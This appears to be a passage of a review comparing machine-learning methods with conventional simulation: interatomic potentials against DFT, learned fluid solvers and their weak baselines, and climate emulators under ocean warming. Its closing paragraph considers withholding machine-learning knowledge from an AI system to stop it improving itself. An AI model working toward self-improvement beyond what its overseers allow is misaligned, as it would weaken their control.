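where the sum runs over the neighbours j, rᵢⱼ is their distance from atom i, η sets the range and f falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff. If η is 0.1 per square ångström and f is close to 1, an atom with neighbours at 2, 2 and 3 Å has G = 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.41 = 1.75. Neither a rotation nor a different numbering of the atoms changes this value. A real potential uses many such numbers, including some that depend on angles, and a small neural network converts them into the energy Eᵢ. Newer models such as MACE learn much of the description themselves. They also pass information between neighbouring atoms several times, so that three rounds with a 6 Å cutoff let an atom respond to others up to 18 Å away.

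The forces come from differentiating the total energy, just as they do for the spring. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss such as

loss = a × (E − E_DFT)² + b × Σᵢ |Fᵢ − Fᵢ,DFT|²,

averaged over the training examples, where a and b set the importance of energies and forces. The forces are valuable because a single DFT calculation on 100 atoms provides one energy but 300 force components.

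The error usually falls as a power law as the amount of data grows. Lysogorskiy and colleagues explain that when noise in the data limits accuracy, the error falls with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error then takes four times as many DFT calculations.

The cutoff also limits how much computation the potential requires. In a solid or liquid, each atom has about the same number of neighbours within the cutoff whatever the size of the system, so doubling the number of atoms only about doubles the computation. But a potential with a short cutoff misses long-range electric forces unless its developers add them separately.

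### How the speed gap grows with size

Suppose one step for 100 atoms takes 60 seconds with DFT and 0.02 seconds with a machine learning potential. If DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms and the potential's grows linearly, the times per step are as follows.

| Atoms | DFT | Machine learning potential | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 0.02 seconds | 3,000× |
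| 1,000 | 17 hours | 0.2 seconds | 300,000× |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 2 seconds | 30,000,000× |

The potential's speedup over DFT grows with the square of the number of atoms, so it is 10,000 times as large for a system with 100 times as many atoms. Simulating 10,000 atoms for a million steps would take 23 days with the potential and 1.9 million years with DFT.

Real programs depart from these simple rules. Small systems leave much of a GPU idle, so the potential's run time may hardly rise between 100 and 1,000 atoms. DFT's run time also tends to grow more slowly than the cube of the number of atoms for small systems, and specialised DFT programs avoid cubic growth for some materials. The speedup of 30 million also assumes a calculation that nobody would run, a million steps of DFT on 10,000 atoms. A researcher without machine learning would use a hand-built potential or study a smaller system.

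### Measured speedups over DFT

Published speedups vary by several orders of magnitude. In the silicon study, the potential took about 0.026 seconds per step on one A100 GPU, while DFT took 54 seconds on 240 cores, so the potential was about 2,000 times faster in elapsed time. Dividing DFT's core-hours by the potential's GPU-hours gives 500,000, but that ratio counts one GPU as equal to one processor core.

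Schaaf, Fako and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Energy Barriers for Catalytic Reaction Pathways*, compared DFT with their machine learning potential on the same hardware. For 84 atoms, a DFT calculation took 33 minutes, while the potential ran at 9.2 steps per second, about 18,000 times faster. The review *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022) reports a speedup of over a million times on ordinary processors for a family of potentials that use precomputed tables, but cautions that the figure depends on the application.

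In *Are Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials Truly Practical?*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 widely used models on a 192-atom system. They used a DGX Spark, a low-cost Nvidia machine, and capped its memory at 80 GB to resemble an ordinary laboratory computer. The large models were only 3 to 5 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom more accurate than the lightweight ones but ran orders of magnitude slower. The slowest model was only marginally faster than DFT.

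| Study | System | Hardware | Speedup over DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, worst case | 192 atoms | DGX Spark for the potential | barely above 1× |
| Weiske and colleagues | Molecule on silicon | One GPU against 240 cores | about 2,000× |
| Schaaf and colleagues | 84 atoms | Same for both | about 18,000× |
| *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* | Several applications | Ordinary processors | over 1,000,000× |

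An improvement of 3 to 5 meV per atom can still matter, because competing crystal structures sometimes differ in energy by no more than that. For many other purposes, it doesn't justify the extra computation. Lysogorskiy and colleagues likewise found that, on a standard materials benchmark, models with three to five rounds of information passing were nearly as accurate as deeper ones.

News articles and press releases often say that machine learning potentials are 10,000 times faster than DFT. In May 2025, for example, Berkeley Lab announced Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large set of DFT calculations it produced with Meta. The announcement says potentials trained on DFT data can make predictions "of the same caliber 10,000 times faster". It cites no measurement and doesn't specify the model, hardware or number of atoms.

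The 10,000-fold figure is plausible for some cases. The speedup was somewhat higher in the 84-atom catalyst test, and the potential in the invented example above would reach 10,000 at about 180 atoms. But at about that size, Kang and colleagues' slowest model fell short of the figure by several orders of magnitude, and for thousands of atoms the figure is probably far too low. The speedup also depends on the kind of DFT. OMol25 used a hybrid functional, which requires much more computation than the semi-local functionals common in materials science, so a potential trained on it is compared with a slower baseline.

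### Speed and accuracy against hand-built potentials

Nobody runs long DFT simulations of large systems, so hand-built potentials are the more realistic baseline for such simulations. In 2022, *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* reported that, on ordinary processors, its learned potentials were about 100 times slower than EAM and 10 times slower than MEAM, which are both hand-built. It predicted that learned potentials would remain slower than hand-built ones.

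In *Machine-learning interatomic potentials from a users perspective*, Leimeroth, Erhard and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of learned potential on an aluminium-copper-zirconium alloy and on silicon-oxygen compounds. A nonlinear version of the atomic cluster expansion (ACE), which describes each atom's surroundings with a systematic series of terms, offered the best compromise between speed and accuracy. MACE was more accurate on both materials but much slower. *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* reached a similar conclusion about these two potentials.

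The learned potentials ACE, MACE and Allegro ran about 100 times faster on a GPU than on a single processor core. Leimeroth and colleagues conclude that learned potentials can now match or overtake hand-built ones, but their comparison uses a GPU only for the learned potentials. A hand-built potential would also run faster on a GPU.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials*, made a fairer comparison with MEAM. Their family of potentials, DPA4C, covers most of the periodic table. They designed it so that, after training, a lookup table can replace the part of the network that depends on the distance between atoms. On the same V100 GPU, the smallest version, DPA4C-Nano, simulated 1.8 times as many atoms per second as MEAM for diamond and 2.5 times as many for copper. EAM is simpler than MEAM and, going by the 2022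 figures, about ten times faster, so the simplest hand-built potentials are probably still faster than DPA4C-Nano.

Li and colleagues also compared DPA4C with other learned potentials that cover many elements. The errors below are average differences from DFT on OMat24, a large collection of calculations on inorganic materials. The speed is the number of atoms one H20 GPU can advance by one step per second.

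| Potential | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Atoms per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA4-Pro | 9.4 | 42.7 | 1,360 |
| MACE-Omat-Medium | 16.3 | 78.4 | 11,500 |
| DPA4C-Plus | 17.0 | 98.6 | 2,160,000 |
| DPA4C-Nano | 33.0 | 140.1 | 16,500,000 |
| NEP89 | 85.5 | 269.9 | 8,570,000 |

DPA4C-Nano was about 12,000 times faster than DPA4-Pro, the most accurate model in the table. The speed gap between two learned potentials can thus be as large as the gap popular accounts describe between learned potentials and DFT. At these rates, simulating a million atoms for a million steps would take DPA4C-Nano about 17 hours and MACE-Omat-Medium nearly three years, if the MACE simulation fit in memory. Some of the difference comes from software, because the models ran in different simulation programs.

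All five versions of DPA4C completed simulations of several million atoms on a single GPU, and 1,024 GPUs together handled 2.048 billion atoms. According to DeepModeling's *10 Million Atoms on a Single GPU*, the developers' own announcement, 2.048 billion atoms correspond to a piece of diamond about 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.36 micrometres. Structures such as the boundaries between crystal grains, which affect a metal's strength, appear at this scale.

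### When the training pays off

The speedups so far leave out the cost of training. The break-even formula that McGreivy and Hakim recommend takes a simple form here, because the same DFT program provides both the training data and the baseline. If the training set contains n calculations of the same size as those the potential will replace, the potential has repaid its cost after

N = (n × t_DFT + C_train) / (t_DFT − t_ML)

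steps. Here t_DFT and t_ML are the times for one step with each method, and C_train is the time for training. Since t_ML is usually tiny in comparison, N is close to n + C_train/t_DFT. The potential therefore pays off once it has replaced slightly more DFT calculations than its training required.

Schaaf and colleagues' catalyst project shows how small that number can be. They studied how carbon dioxide turns into methanol on indium oxide and needed 622 DFT calculations for training. At 33 minutes each, these took 342 hours. If training took another 24 hours, then

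N = (342 + 24) / 0.55 ≈ 670 steps.

Finding the reaction path directly with DFT would have taken about 5,000 calculations, more than seven times as many as the potential required. The researchers then used the potential for 6.4 million further steps to study the effects of temperature. These steps took about eight days and would have taken about 400 years with DFT.

The training set was so small because Schaaf and colleagues used the potential's uncertainty estimates to select most of the examples. They ran simulations with an early version of the potential that also estimated its uncertainty for each atom. Whenever that uncertainty passed 50 meV, they stopped the simulation, ran DFT on that arrangement of atoms, added the result to the training data and retrained the potential.

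A potential that covers many kinds of chemistry needs far more data. OMol25 contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, according to *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025). Berkeley Lab says the calculations took six billion processor hours. By the formula, a potential trained on all of them would have to run for at least 140 million steps, or about 140 simulations of one nanosecond each on similar systems, before it saved computation overall. Many research groups share the dataset, so together they could reach that total quickly. Training can take very little computing time by comparison. DPA4C-Nano trained on OMat24 in 6.8 GPU-hours, while a larger model, EquiformerV3, needed about 7,300.

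### Errors inherited from DFT

The tests above measure how closely a potential reproduces DFT, but its error against the real material has two parts:

E_ML − E_true = (E_ML − E_DFT) + (E_DFT − E_true).

Training on DFT data reduces only a machine learning potential's error relative to DFT, not the error in DFT itself. If DFT underestimates the strength of a bond, a potential that fits DFT perfectly will too. The two errors occasionally cancel, but only by chance.

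Errors in DFT can greatly change predicted reaction rates. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to exp(−B/kT), where B is the energy barrier the atoms must cross and kT is about 0.043 eV at 500 K. Schaaf and colleagues' potential matched the DFT barriers to within 0.05 eV, and an error of that size changes the rate about threefold. The DFT barriers themselves can be much further off. In Luise and colleagues' tests on a standard set of reactions between small molecules, a common type of semi-local functional had an average barrier error of 7.8 kcal/mol, or 0.34 eV, which would change the rate about 2,700-fold at 500 K. Errors for reactions on a surface may be larger or smaller, and comparing a potential with DFT does not measure them.

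A machine learning potential is therefore more accurate than hand-built potentials, but not more accurate than the DFT calculations it was trained on. Hand-built potentials also have errors relative to experiment, and their simple formulas leave little room to correct those errors. Most benchmarks of learned potentials do not measure how much more accurate they are than hand-built ones. Leimeroth and colleagues, for example, included an EAM potential in their speed comparison but not in their accuracy comparison.

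Greater speed can still bring a simulation closer to experiment. In the silicon study, ten DFT trajectories missed the way the molecule most often attaches to the surface in experiments. Weiske and colleagues ran 1,000 trajectories with their potential, and these matched the experimental pattern much better. The potential was no more accurate than DFT at any single step, but ten runs had been too few to show what usually happens. Speed also let Schaaf and colleagues test many more reaction paths, and they found one whose highest barrier was 40% lower than that of the path in an earlier DFT study.

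### Failures in simulations and on unfamiliar materials

A potential with a low average error on a test set can still produce an unrealistic simulation. A small error in the forces can push the atoms into an arrangement unlike anything in the training data, where the potential may predict even worse forces that push them further from realistic positions. Schaaf and colleagues saw this in an early version of their potential. After 78 femtoseconds, its uncertainty about one hydrogen atom rose sharply, and a bond broke that should have held.

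Weiske and colleagues found that the potential with the lowest error wasn't the best for simulation. They trained one version from scratch on their own data and fine-tuned another from MACE-MP-0, a general potential trained on about 1.5 million arrangements of atoms. The table also includes MACE-MP-0 without fine-tuning.

| Potential | Force error (eV/Å) | Behaviour in simulations |
|---|---|---|
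| Trained from scratch | 0.030 | Molecule left the surface intact in over 30% of runs |
| Fine-tuned | 0.040 | Closest to experiment |
| MACE-MP-0 unchanged | Higher than both | Broke carbon–carbon bonds in about 20% of runs |

The version trained from scratch was trained only on the atomic arrangements in ten DFT trajectories. The fine-tuned version had a larger error on these arrangements, but it had also been trained on many other materials, which probably helped when a simulation reached an arrangement outside those trajectories.

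Leimeroth and colleagues checked whether their potentials conserve energy, as an isolated system must, in simulations of 100,000 steps. On the alloy, energy drifted only slightly with most potentials, but a simulation with a Behler–Parrinello-type potential suddenly overheated because the potential predicted extremely large forces on some atoms. On silica, three types, including MACE, failed at high temperatures. Three of the potentials also wrongly predicted that the most stable form of silica is moganite, a rarer mineral, rather than quartz. The two have very similar energies, so a small error can reverse their order.

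Machine learning potentials make larger errors on unfamiliar chemistry. Li and colleagues tested potentials trained on OMol25 on molecules whose compositions were not in the training data. The average error in total energy was 41 kcal/mol for DPA4C-Nano and 17 for DPA4C-Plus, but only 1.8 for the much slower eSEN. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kcal/mol for reactions. Errors in total energy partly cancel when two similar arrangements of atoms are compared, but the smallest models, though fast, are clearly less accurate here.

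Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues designed the benchmark *MLIP Arena* (2025) to expose such problems. They criticise existing benchmarks for letting test data leak into training and for relying too heavily on errors relative to one version of DFT. They test instead whether a potential respects basic physics, describes chemical reactions and remains stable under extreme conditions, and they report important failures in current general-purpose models. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (2025) similarly argues that fitting DFT energies and forces is not enough to produce a potential that works for all materials.

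Hand-built potentials are also unreliable outside the conditions researchers fitted them to, but some of their failures are milder. The Lennard-Jones formula always pushes atoms apart when they come too close. A learned potential may let them collapse into each other unless its training data include atoms that close together or its developers build in a repulsive term. Schaaf and colleagues therefore added pairs of closely spaced atoms to their training set.

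### Learning a better density functional

Researchers also use deep learning to improve DFT itself. Skala, a neural network from Microsoft Research, replaces the exchange-correlation functional and leaves the rest of the DFT calculation unchanged, including the loop that finds the electron density.

Skala can exceed the accuracy of existing functionals because it learns from calculations more accurate than DFT. Luise and colleagues trained the current version, Skala 1.1, on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from computationally demanding methods that approximate the full wavefunction. They first trained the network on fixed densities from an existing functional. In a shorter second phase, they used densities from calculations that used Skala itself, because a functional must also give good results inside the self-consistent loop.

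On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala had an overall error of 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid functional in the comparison and 5.6 for the best established semi-local one. Skala came first on 32 of the 55 tests, and Luise and colleagues had removed nearly all molecules in the collection from its training data. Their comparison left out local hybrids, a class of functional that needs more computation and is not yet widely used. Some local hybrids also contain neural networks and have reported errors as low as 2.47 kcal/mol, but these were trained on parts of the benchmark.

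Skala's computation time grows with the cube of system size, like that of a semi-local functional, whereas a hybrid's grows faster. Skala therefore reduces how much accuracy DFT users must give up for speed, but it is still much too slow to replace a machine learning potential in long simulations. It could instead provide more accurate training data for such potentials, which would reduce the errors they inherit.

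Skala still has some of DFT's known weaknesses. On problems chosen to reveal self-interaction error, its average error was 12.7 kcal/mol, compared with 8.7 for the hybrid functional M06-2X. It also relies on a conventional correction for the weak long-range attraction between molecules. Its training data consist mostly of molecules, and the evidence on solids is mixed. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) tested it on 22 solids, 15 of which also had published results for hybrid functionals. Whether Skala or HSE, a hybrid common in solid-state physics, had the smaller average error depended on which reference values were used.

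## Fluid and climate simulation: how much of the reported speedup is real

Fluid simulation predicts how liquids and gases move, for uses ranging from vehicle design to climate projection. Speed is the main advantage of most learned fluid solvers, as it is for machine learning potentials. Many articles report speedups of a thousandfold or more.

Most of the large speedups came from comparisons with slow or needlessly accurate conventional solvers. In a 2026 test at equal accuracy, a network simulated a two-dimensional flow about ten times faster than an efficient conventional solver, but it could not match that solver's best accuracy. Climate emulators, which imitate the atmosphere or ocean over decades, reproduce the recent climate well, but three of eight models implausibly predicted cooling over land when researchers uniformly warmed the simulated oceans.

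### How solvers step a flow forward

Like a physics-based weather model, a conventional fluid solver updates a grid of cells in small time steps. Suppose dye drifts down a channel at speed u. If cᵢ is the amount of dye in cell i, Δx the length of a cell and Δt the time step, a simple update rule is

new cᵢ = cᵢ − (uΔt/Δx) × (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁).

With water moving at 1 metre per second, 10-metre cells and 5-second steps, uΔt/Δx is 0.5, so each cell passes half its dye to the next cell in every step. If one cell starts with 8 grams of dye, three neighbouring cells hold 2, 4 and 2 grams after two steps. Real dye carried at a steady speed would have moved 10 metres without spreading. Smaller cells reduce this artificial blurring.

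Smaller cells also require shorter time steps. Under this rule, the water must not cross more than one cell per step, a limit called the CFL condition. With 20-second steps, the first cell would end up with −8 grams of dye, and the errors would keep growing. Halving the cell width therefore doubles the number of steps. In two dimensions it also quadruples the number of cells, so the simulation takes 8 times as much work. In three dimensions it takes 16 times as much.

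Real flows obey the Navier–Stokes equations, in which the fluid also carries its own motion along. In two dimensions they can take the form

∂ω/∂t = −v·∇ω + ν∇²ω + f,

where ω is the local rotation of the fluid, v its velocity, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. For smooth flows, a pseudospectral solver is very efficient. It writes the flow as a sum of waves, which turns the calculation of slopes into simple multiplication.

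A learned solver can save work by replacing many time steps with one. The best-known example is the Fourier neural operator. Each of its layers splits the flow into waves, multiplies the longest waves by learned numbers, converts the result back to the grid and adds a local correction. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) trained a version that advances a flow by one unit of time in a single pass. On a 64 × 64 grid, their pseudospectral solver takes 128 steps to cover the same interval and evaluates the equations four times per step.

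Other learned solvers keep the equations but use a coarser grid and a network that compensates for the lost detail. In 2021 Kochkov and colleagues reported that such a solver matched the accuracy of a conventional one with cells 8 to 10 times smaller in each direction. In two dimensions, a grid 10 times coarser needs about a thousandth of the work. The reported speedup was only 40- to 80-fold, presumably because running the network in every cell offset much of the saving.

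### The survey of weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with a conventional method's. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and the articles that cited two well-known papers. Of 358 candidates, 82 met their criteria, and 76 of those claimed to outperform the conventional method. They excluded weather and climate models.

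McGreivy and Hakim then checked each of the 76 articles against their two rules, which require comparing at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and against an efficient conventional method. Sixty articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule, two more were doubtful, and 14 appeared to be fair. Reported gains tended to be smaller in the fair comparisons. Because these verdicts involve some judgement, McGreivy and Hakim invited the original researchers to point out mistakes. They received 15 replies, six of which expressed disagreement, and changed six of the 76 entries in their table in response to the feedback.

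The most cited article in the survey introduced the Fourier neural operator. It reported that the network simulated a two-dimensional flow on a 256 × 256 grid in 0.005 seconds, while a pseudospectral solver took 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long. The article's headline claim was a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude, but the solver was much more accurate than the network.

McGreivy and Hakim solved the same problem with a discontinuous Galerkin method, which describes the flow inside each cell with a curved surface instead of a single value. It matched the network's accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell needs eight numbers, so the grid stores 392 numbers instead of the original grid's 65,536. Against this solver, the network's speedup fell to 7-fold. Some of that remaining speedup comes from hardware, because the network ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a laptop processor.

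They re-ran the comparisons from nine other articles with stronger baselines. The table shows five of the ten results. DeepONet is another type of network that learns to solve equations, and Burgers' equation is a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid.

| Learned solver | Problem | Original claim | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Two-dimensional flow | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
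| Kochkov and colleagues' coarse-grid solver | Two-dimensional flow | 80× faster | Slightly slower |
| DeepONet | Material carried at constant speed | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers' equation | 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| Learned coarse-grid formula | Burgers' equation | 4–8× fewer unknowns | 2–4× fewer unknowns |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger conventional method outperformed the learned one. Kochkov and colleagues compared methods at equal accuracy, but their baseline was inefficient for this kind of flow. On a GPU, a pseudospectral solver was more than 80 times faster than that baseline, which eliminated the entire reported speedup. The ten articles were not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. Very efficient conventional methods exist for such problems,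 so learned solvers might do better on complicated three-dimensional flows.

The survey also found signs of selective reporting. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative results.

Stronger evidence of biased reporting comes from articles on physics-informed neural networks, which train on the equation itself and usually need a new training run for each problem. Researchers know that these networks are much slower than conventional solvers, but of 60 articles that used them, only 7 compared their speed with a conventional solver's, 5 of them in the abstract. By contrast, of the 76 articles that claimed a method was faster or needed less computation, 61 reported this in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim say this pattern is evidence of bias but does not prove it.

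### Benchmarks since the survey

Brandstetter (2024) replied in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* that the analysis had revealed difficulties with fair comparison and that the field needs stronger benchmark problems. Brandstetter was also the lead author of one of the ten re-run articles, and its solver was about 1,000 times slower than a good conventional method.

Huang and Stuart's benchmark follows both rules. They varied the grid and network size, then plotted error against computing time for each method. They deliberately excluded the computing time spent on training, a choice that favors the networks. On the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes problem, the network was about ten times faster than the pseudospectral solver at comparable accuracy, on both CPUs and GPUs.

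The network was faster than the solver because it took far fewer time steps, and time steps have to be computed one after another, however many calculations the chip can do in parallel. It did not clearly need less arithmetic. The speedup from taking fewer steps comes from learning, since the conventional solver would become unstable with such long steps.

In a second test, on flow through porous rock, the network was faster because it suited the hardware well. It needed far more arithmetic than the conventional solver, but it was slightly faster on a CPU and about ten times faster still when moved to a GPU. Huang and Stuart ran the conventional solver only on a single CPU core, so their result does not show how much of the lead would remain if both methods used a GPU.

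Their third test predicted the air pressure on the surface of a car. The conventional program OpenFOAM took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to come within 12.1% of its own fully converged solution. The network's average error was 12.0%, although this was measured against simulations from a different dataset. The network was much faster, partly because it predicted only the surface pressure, while OpenFOAM calculated the whole flow around the car. An engineer who needs only the surface pressure gets the full benefit. But the network made much larger errors on some designs, and the largest was for a tall vehicle with sharp pressure changes over the hood.

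The conventional solvers were better for high accuracy in all three tests. On the porous-rock problem, eight times as much training data reduced the network's error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as much data, and larger networks helped little. A conventional solver can become more accurate simply by using a finer grid.

Finer grids can also make a network harder to justify. In Huang and colleagues' study of porous flow, the break-even point rose from about 30,000 predictions on a 64 × 64 grid to 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The network needed more computation for each prediction on the finer grid, but its accuracy depended on its training data and hardly improved, so a coarse conventional simulation could still match it.

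Results for other flows are mixed. *FD-Bench* (2025) compared networks with pseudospectral solvers at several resolutions and reported significant speedups over the solvers with 128 and 256 points per side. For three-dimensional convection, in which heat from below drives the fluid, *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025) compared a network with a highly optimised solver. A single simulation took about as long with either method, and the network was much faster only when it ran many simulations at once.

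Hardware can greatly affect the reported speedup, as it does in seismic wave simulation. An earlier study reported that a neural network on a GPU was about ten million times faster than conventional code on a CPU cluster. *Are Fourier Neural Operators Really Faster for Time-Domain Wave Propagation?* (2025) ran conventional wave codes on a GPU, using the same grid as the network. The network was slower in every case, by factors of 1.4 to more than 80.

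Long simulations of turbulence remain difficult for networks because errors build up from step to step. *TurtLES* (2026) tests this with 400 detailed simulations of turbulent flow behind cylinders. Several networks were reasonably accurate over short periods, but their stability over long periods varied greatly. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) recommends judging a network's accuracy under new conditions separately from the total computation it requires, and attributes earlier overoptimism to treating the two as one question.

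### What hardware gives conventional code

Conventional solvers can also run on GPUs, but someone has to rewrite them first. Until recently, most climate models were written in Fortran for ordinary processors. Gavin (2026) notes in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the blog RealClimate, that a few groups began translating their code, which took years and millions of dollars, but most could not afford to.

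AI coding agents have made such translations much easier. Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used them in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* to translate FESOM2, a global ocean and sea-ice model, into JAX, a Python framework that runs on GPUs. The new version solves the same equations as the original and contains no neural network. The agents translated an intermediate C version one routine at a time. The researchers then checked that each routine's output agreed with the C version's almost to the limit of rounding error.

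They also simulated the years 1958 to 2019 with both the Fortran and the Python model. The two models' average sea surface temperatures typically differed by 0.004 °C, while each differed from observations by 0.61 °C. The simulation had to be long because an early version of the translation had slowly leaked fresh water, an error visible only as a drift in salinity over decades.

The table gives the speed of both versions on a mesh with about 1° spacing. The A100 and GH200 are Nvidia chips, and the GH200 is newer.

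| Version | Hardware | Simulated years per day |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 128 processor cores | 4.5 |
| Python | One A100 | 21 |
| Python | Four A100s | 58 |
| Fortran | 512 processor cores | 88 |
| Python | Four GH200s | 113 |

Koldunov and colleagues call the Fortran result faster than any of their GPU runs, but their own figure for four GH200s is higher.

The speedup from a GPU depends heavily on the baseline. The Python model ran almost five times faster on one A100 than on 128 CPU cores, but it is inefficient on CPUs. The Fortran model simulated about 22 years per day for every 128 cores, so one A100 roughly matches 128 cores running well-tuned code. If the Fortran model's speed is proportional to the number of cores, one A100 is about 120 times faster than a single core. A learned solver on a GPU could therefore run about 120 times faster than single-core code without any benefit from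 learning.

Each added GPU helps less than the last, because the GPUs have to exchange data at the edges of their regions in every step. On this mesh, four A100s were only 2.7 times as fast as one. Larger meshes keep more GPUs busy. With a spacing of about 5 km, the model simulated 1.5 years per day on 64 A100s and 2.8 years per day on 64 GH200s.

### Climate emulators within their training range

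A climate emulator replaces the equations. ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps, as GraphCast does, but continues for decades of simulated time. Samudra is a similar emulator for the ocean. Gavin thinks such emulators appear to do well in limited situations. Researchers can also check them against the physics-based models they imitate, which helps users decide how much to trust them.

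In the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), six groups trained eight models on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given only sunlight and observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years tested the models outside their training period. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model, for accuracy but not speed.

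Most of the learned models had smaller errors in average climate than GFDL-CM4. Scoring against ERA5 favors the learned models, as it favored GraphCast, and nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to match that dataset. The learned models also reproduced how the atmosphere responds to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, but their day-to-day variations were typically 2% to 10% too small for most quantities.

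Long-term warming was harder to simulate. Several models underestimated it in the test period, and two of them, including the project's version of ACE, also reproduced the trend poorly in their training data.

### Warming the oceans

AIMIP also tested the models outside their training range by making the sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. Physics-based models predict that the air over the ocean warms by about the same amount and the air over land warms more. The table covers seven of the eight models because the eighth is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.

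| Models | Response of air temperature |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Fairly close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean and cooling over land |

No observations exist for such a world, so the standard is the predictions of physics-based models. Those models could be wrong about the details, but it seems very unlikely that land would cool beside a much warmer ocean.

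A model can learn the wrong cause when several quantities change together in its training data. Suppose air temperature really rises by 1 °C for every 1 °C of ocean warming, and that carbon dioxide (CO₂) rose by 100 parts per million for every degree of ocean warming in the record. Then the rule

air warming = w × ocean warming + (1 − w) × (CO₂ rise / 100)

fits the record perfectly for any value of w. If training happens to settle on w = 0.2, the model will look flawless until someone warms the ocean by 4 °C and leaves CO₂ unchanged. It will then predict only 0.8 °C of warming in the air.

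According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), versions of ACE that received CO₂ as an input appear to have relied on its steady rise more than on ocean temperature. AIMIP did not allow CO₂ as an input, partly because a model could infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened. Without CO₂ as an input, ACE2.1 failed to learn the warming trend properly from the ocean. A physics-based model warms when its ocean warms, even if CO₂ stays at its pre-industrial level.

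Gavin describes another misleading correlation. The weather a few hours from now usually resembles the weather now, so a model can achieve a low training error by predicting little change. If the ocean suddenly warms, the model may keep the air near its old temperature, whereas a physics-based model calculates the heat flowing from the water into the air.

This cannot explain every failure, because cBottle-1.3 also cooled the land even though it generates each weather snapshot without using the previous state. Henn and colleagues considered whether the cause was how the models fill in missing ocean temperatures over land. Some models insert a constant that stays the same when the ocean warms, which might lead them to keep the land cool. But ArchesWeather inserts a constant and still warmed the land, and ACE2.1 cooled the land without inserting one.

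Emulators learn some physical relationships. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) tested an earlier version of ACE by warming small patches of ocean in the model. The energy leaving the Earth changed as scientists expect, although the model probably underestimated the response to historical warming.

Better training data may help emulators separate cause from correlation. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes physics-based simulations in which the ocean warms as observed while CO₂ stays at its 1979 level. Gavin reports early results suggesting that emulators might learn more from simulations with almost random ocean temperatures, because past weather would then be a poor guide. Both approaches need a physics-based model to generate the data. Gavin points out that current emulators do not respond to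 CO₂ itself, so they cannot yet replace climate models for projecting the effects of emissions.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model uses equations for the processes scientists can calculate well and a neural network for the rest. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, solves the equations for large-scale air movement on a grid of 2.8°, or about 300 km. A network supplies the effects of processes, such as clouds, that are too small for this grid to represent. The developers trained the network while running it inside the solver, so the network learned to work with the solver's errors.

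The equations also let NeuralGCM enforce some physical rules. It calculates rainfall from the water entering and leaving each column of air. If the result is negative, it adjusts evaporation until the water budget balances.

NeuralGCM-HRD, a version with more detailed output, was one of the two models that responded most plausibly to a warmer ocean. Its physics core may be the reason, but AIMIP is weak evidence for this because DLESyM did about as well on temperature without one, and NeuralGCM was the only hybrid in the comparison.

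Few other climate models have successfully combined physics with learned components, and Gavin thinks progress has been slower than expected. Connecting Python networks to Fortran models is difficult, and the networks produce nonsense or crash the simulation more often than conventional formulas do. Translations into JAX, such as FESOM2-JAX, could remove the first obstacle. JAX can also calculate how a small change anywhere in the simulation affects the result, which developers need to train a network inside the model. For FESOM2-JAX, this calculation takes about 4.7 times as long as an ordinary time step on one A100, and memory limits it to about a day of simulated time unless the program repeats some calculations. Koldunov and colleagues are still working on hybrid versions.

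## What an AI system without machine learning knowledge would give up

If developers kept an AI system ignorant of machine learning so that it could not improve itself, the system could not train its own AlphaFold or GraphCast. It would have to rely on conventional methods such as docking, numerical weather prediction and density functional theory, and would do worse wherever deep learning outperforms them.

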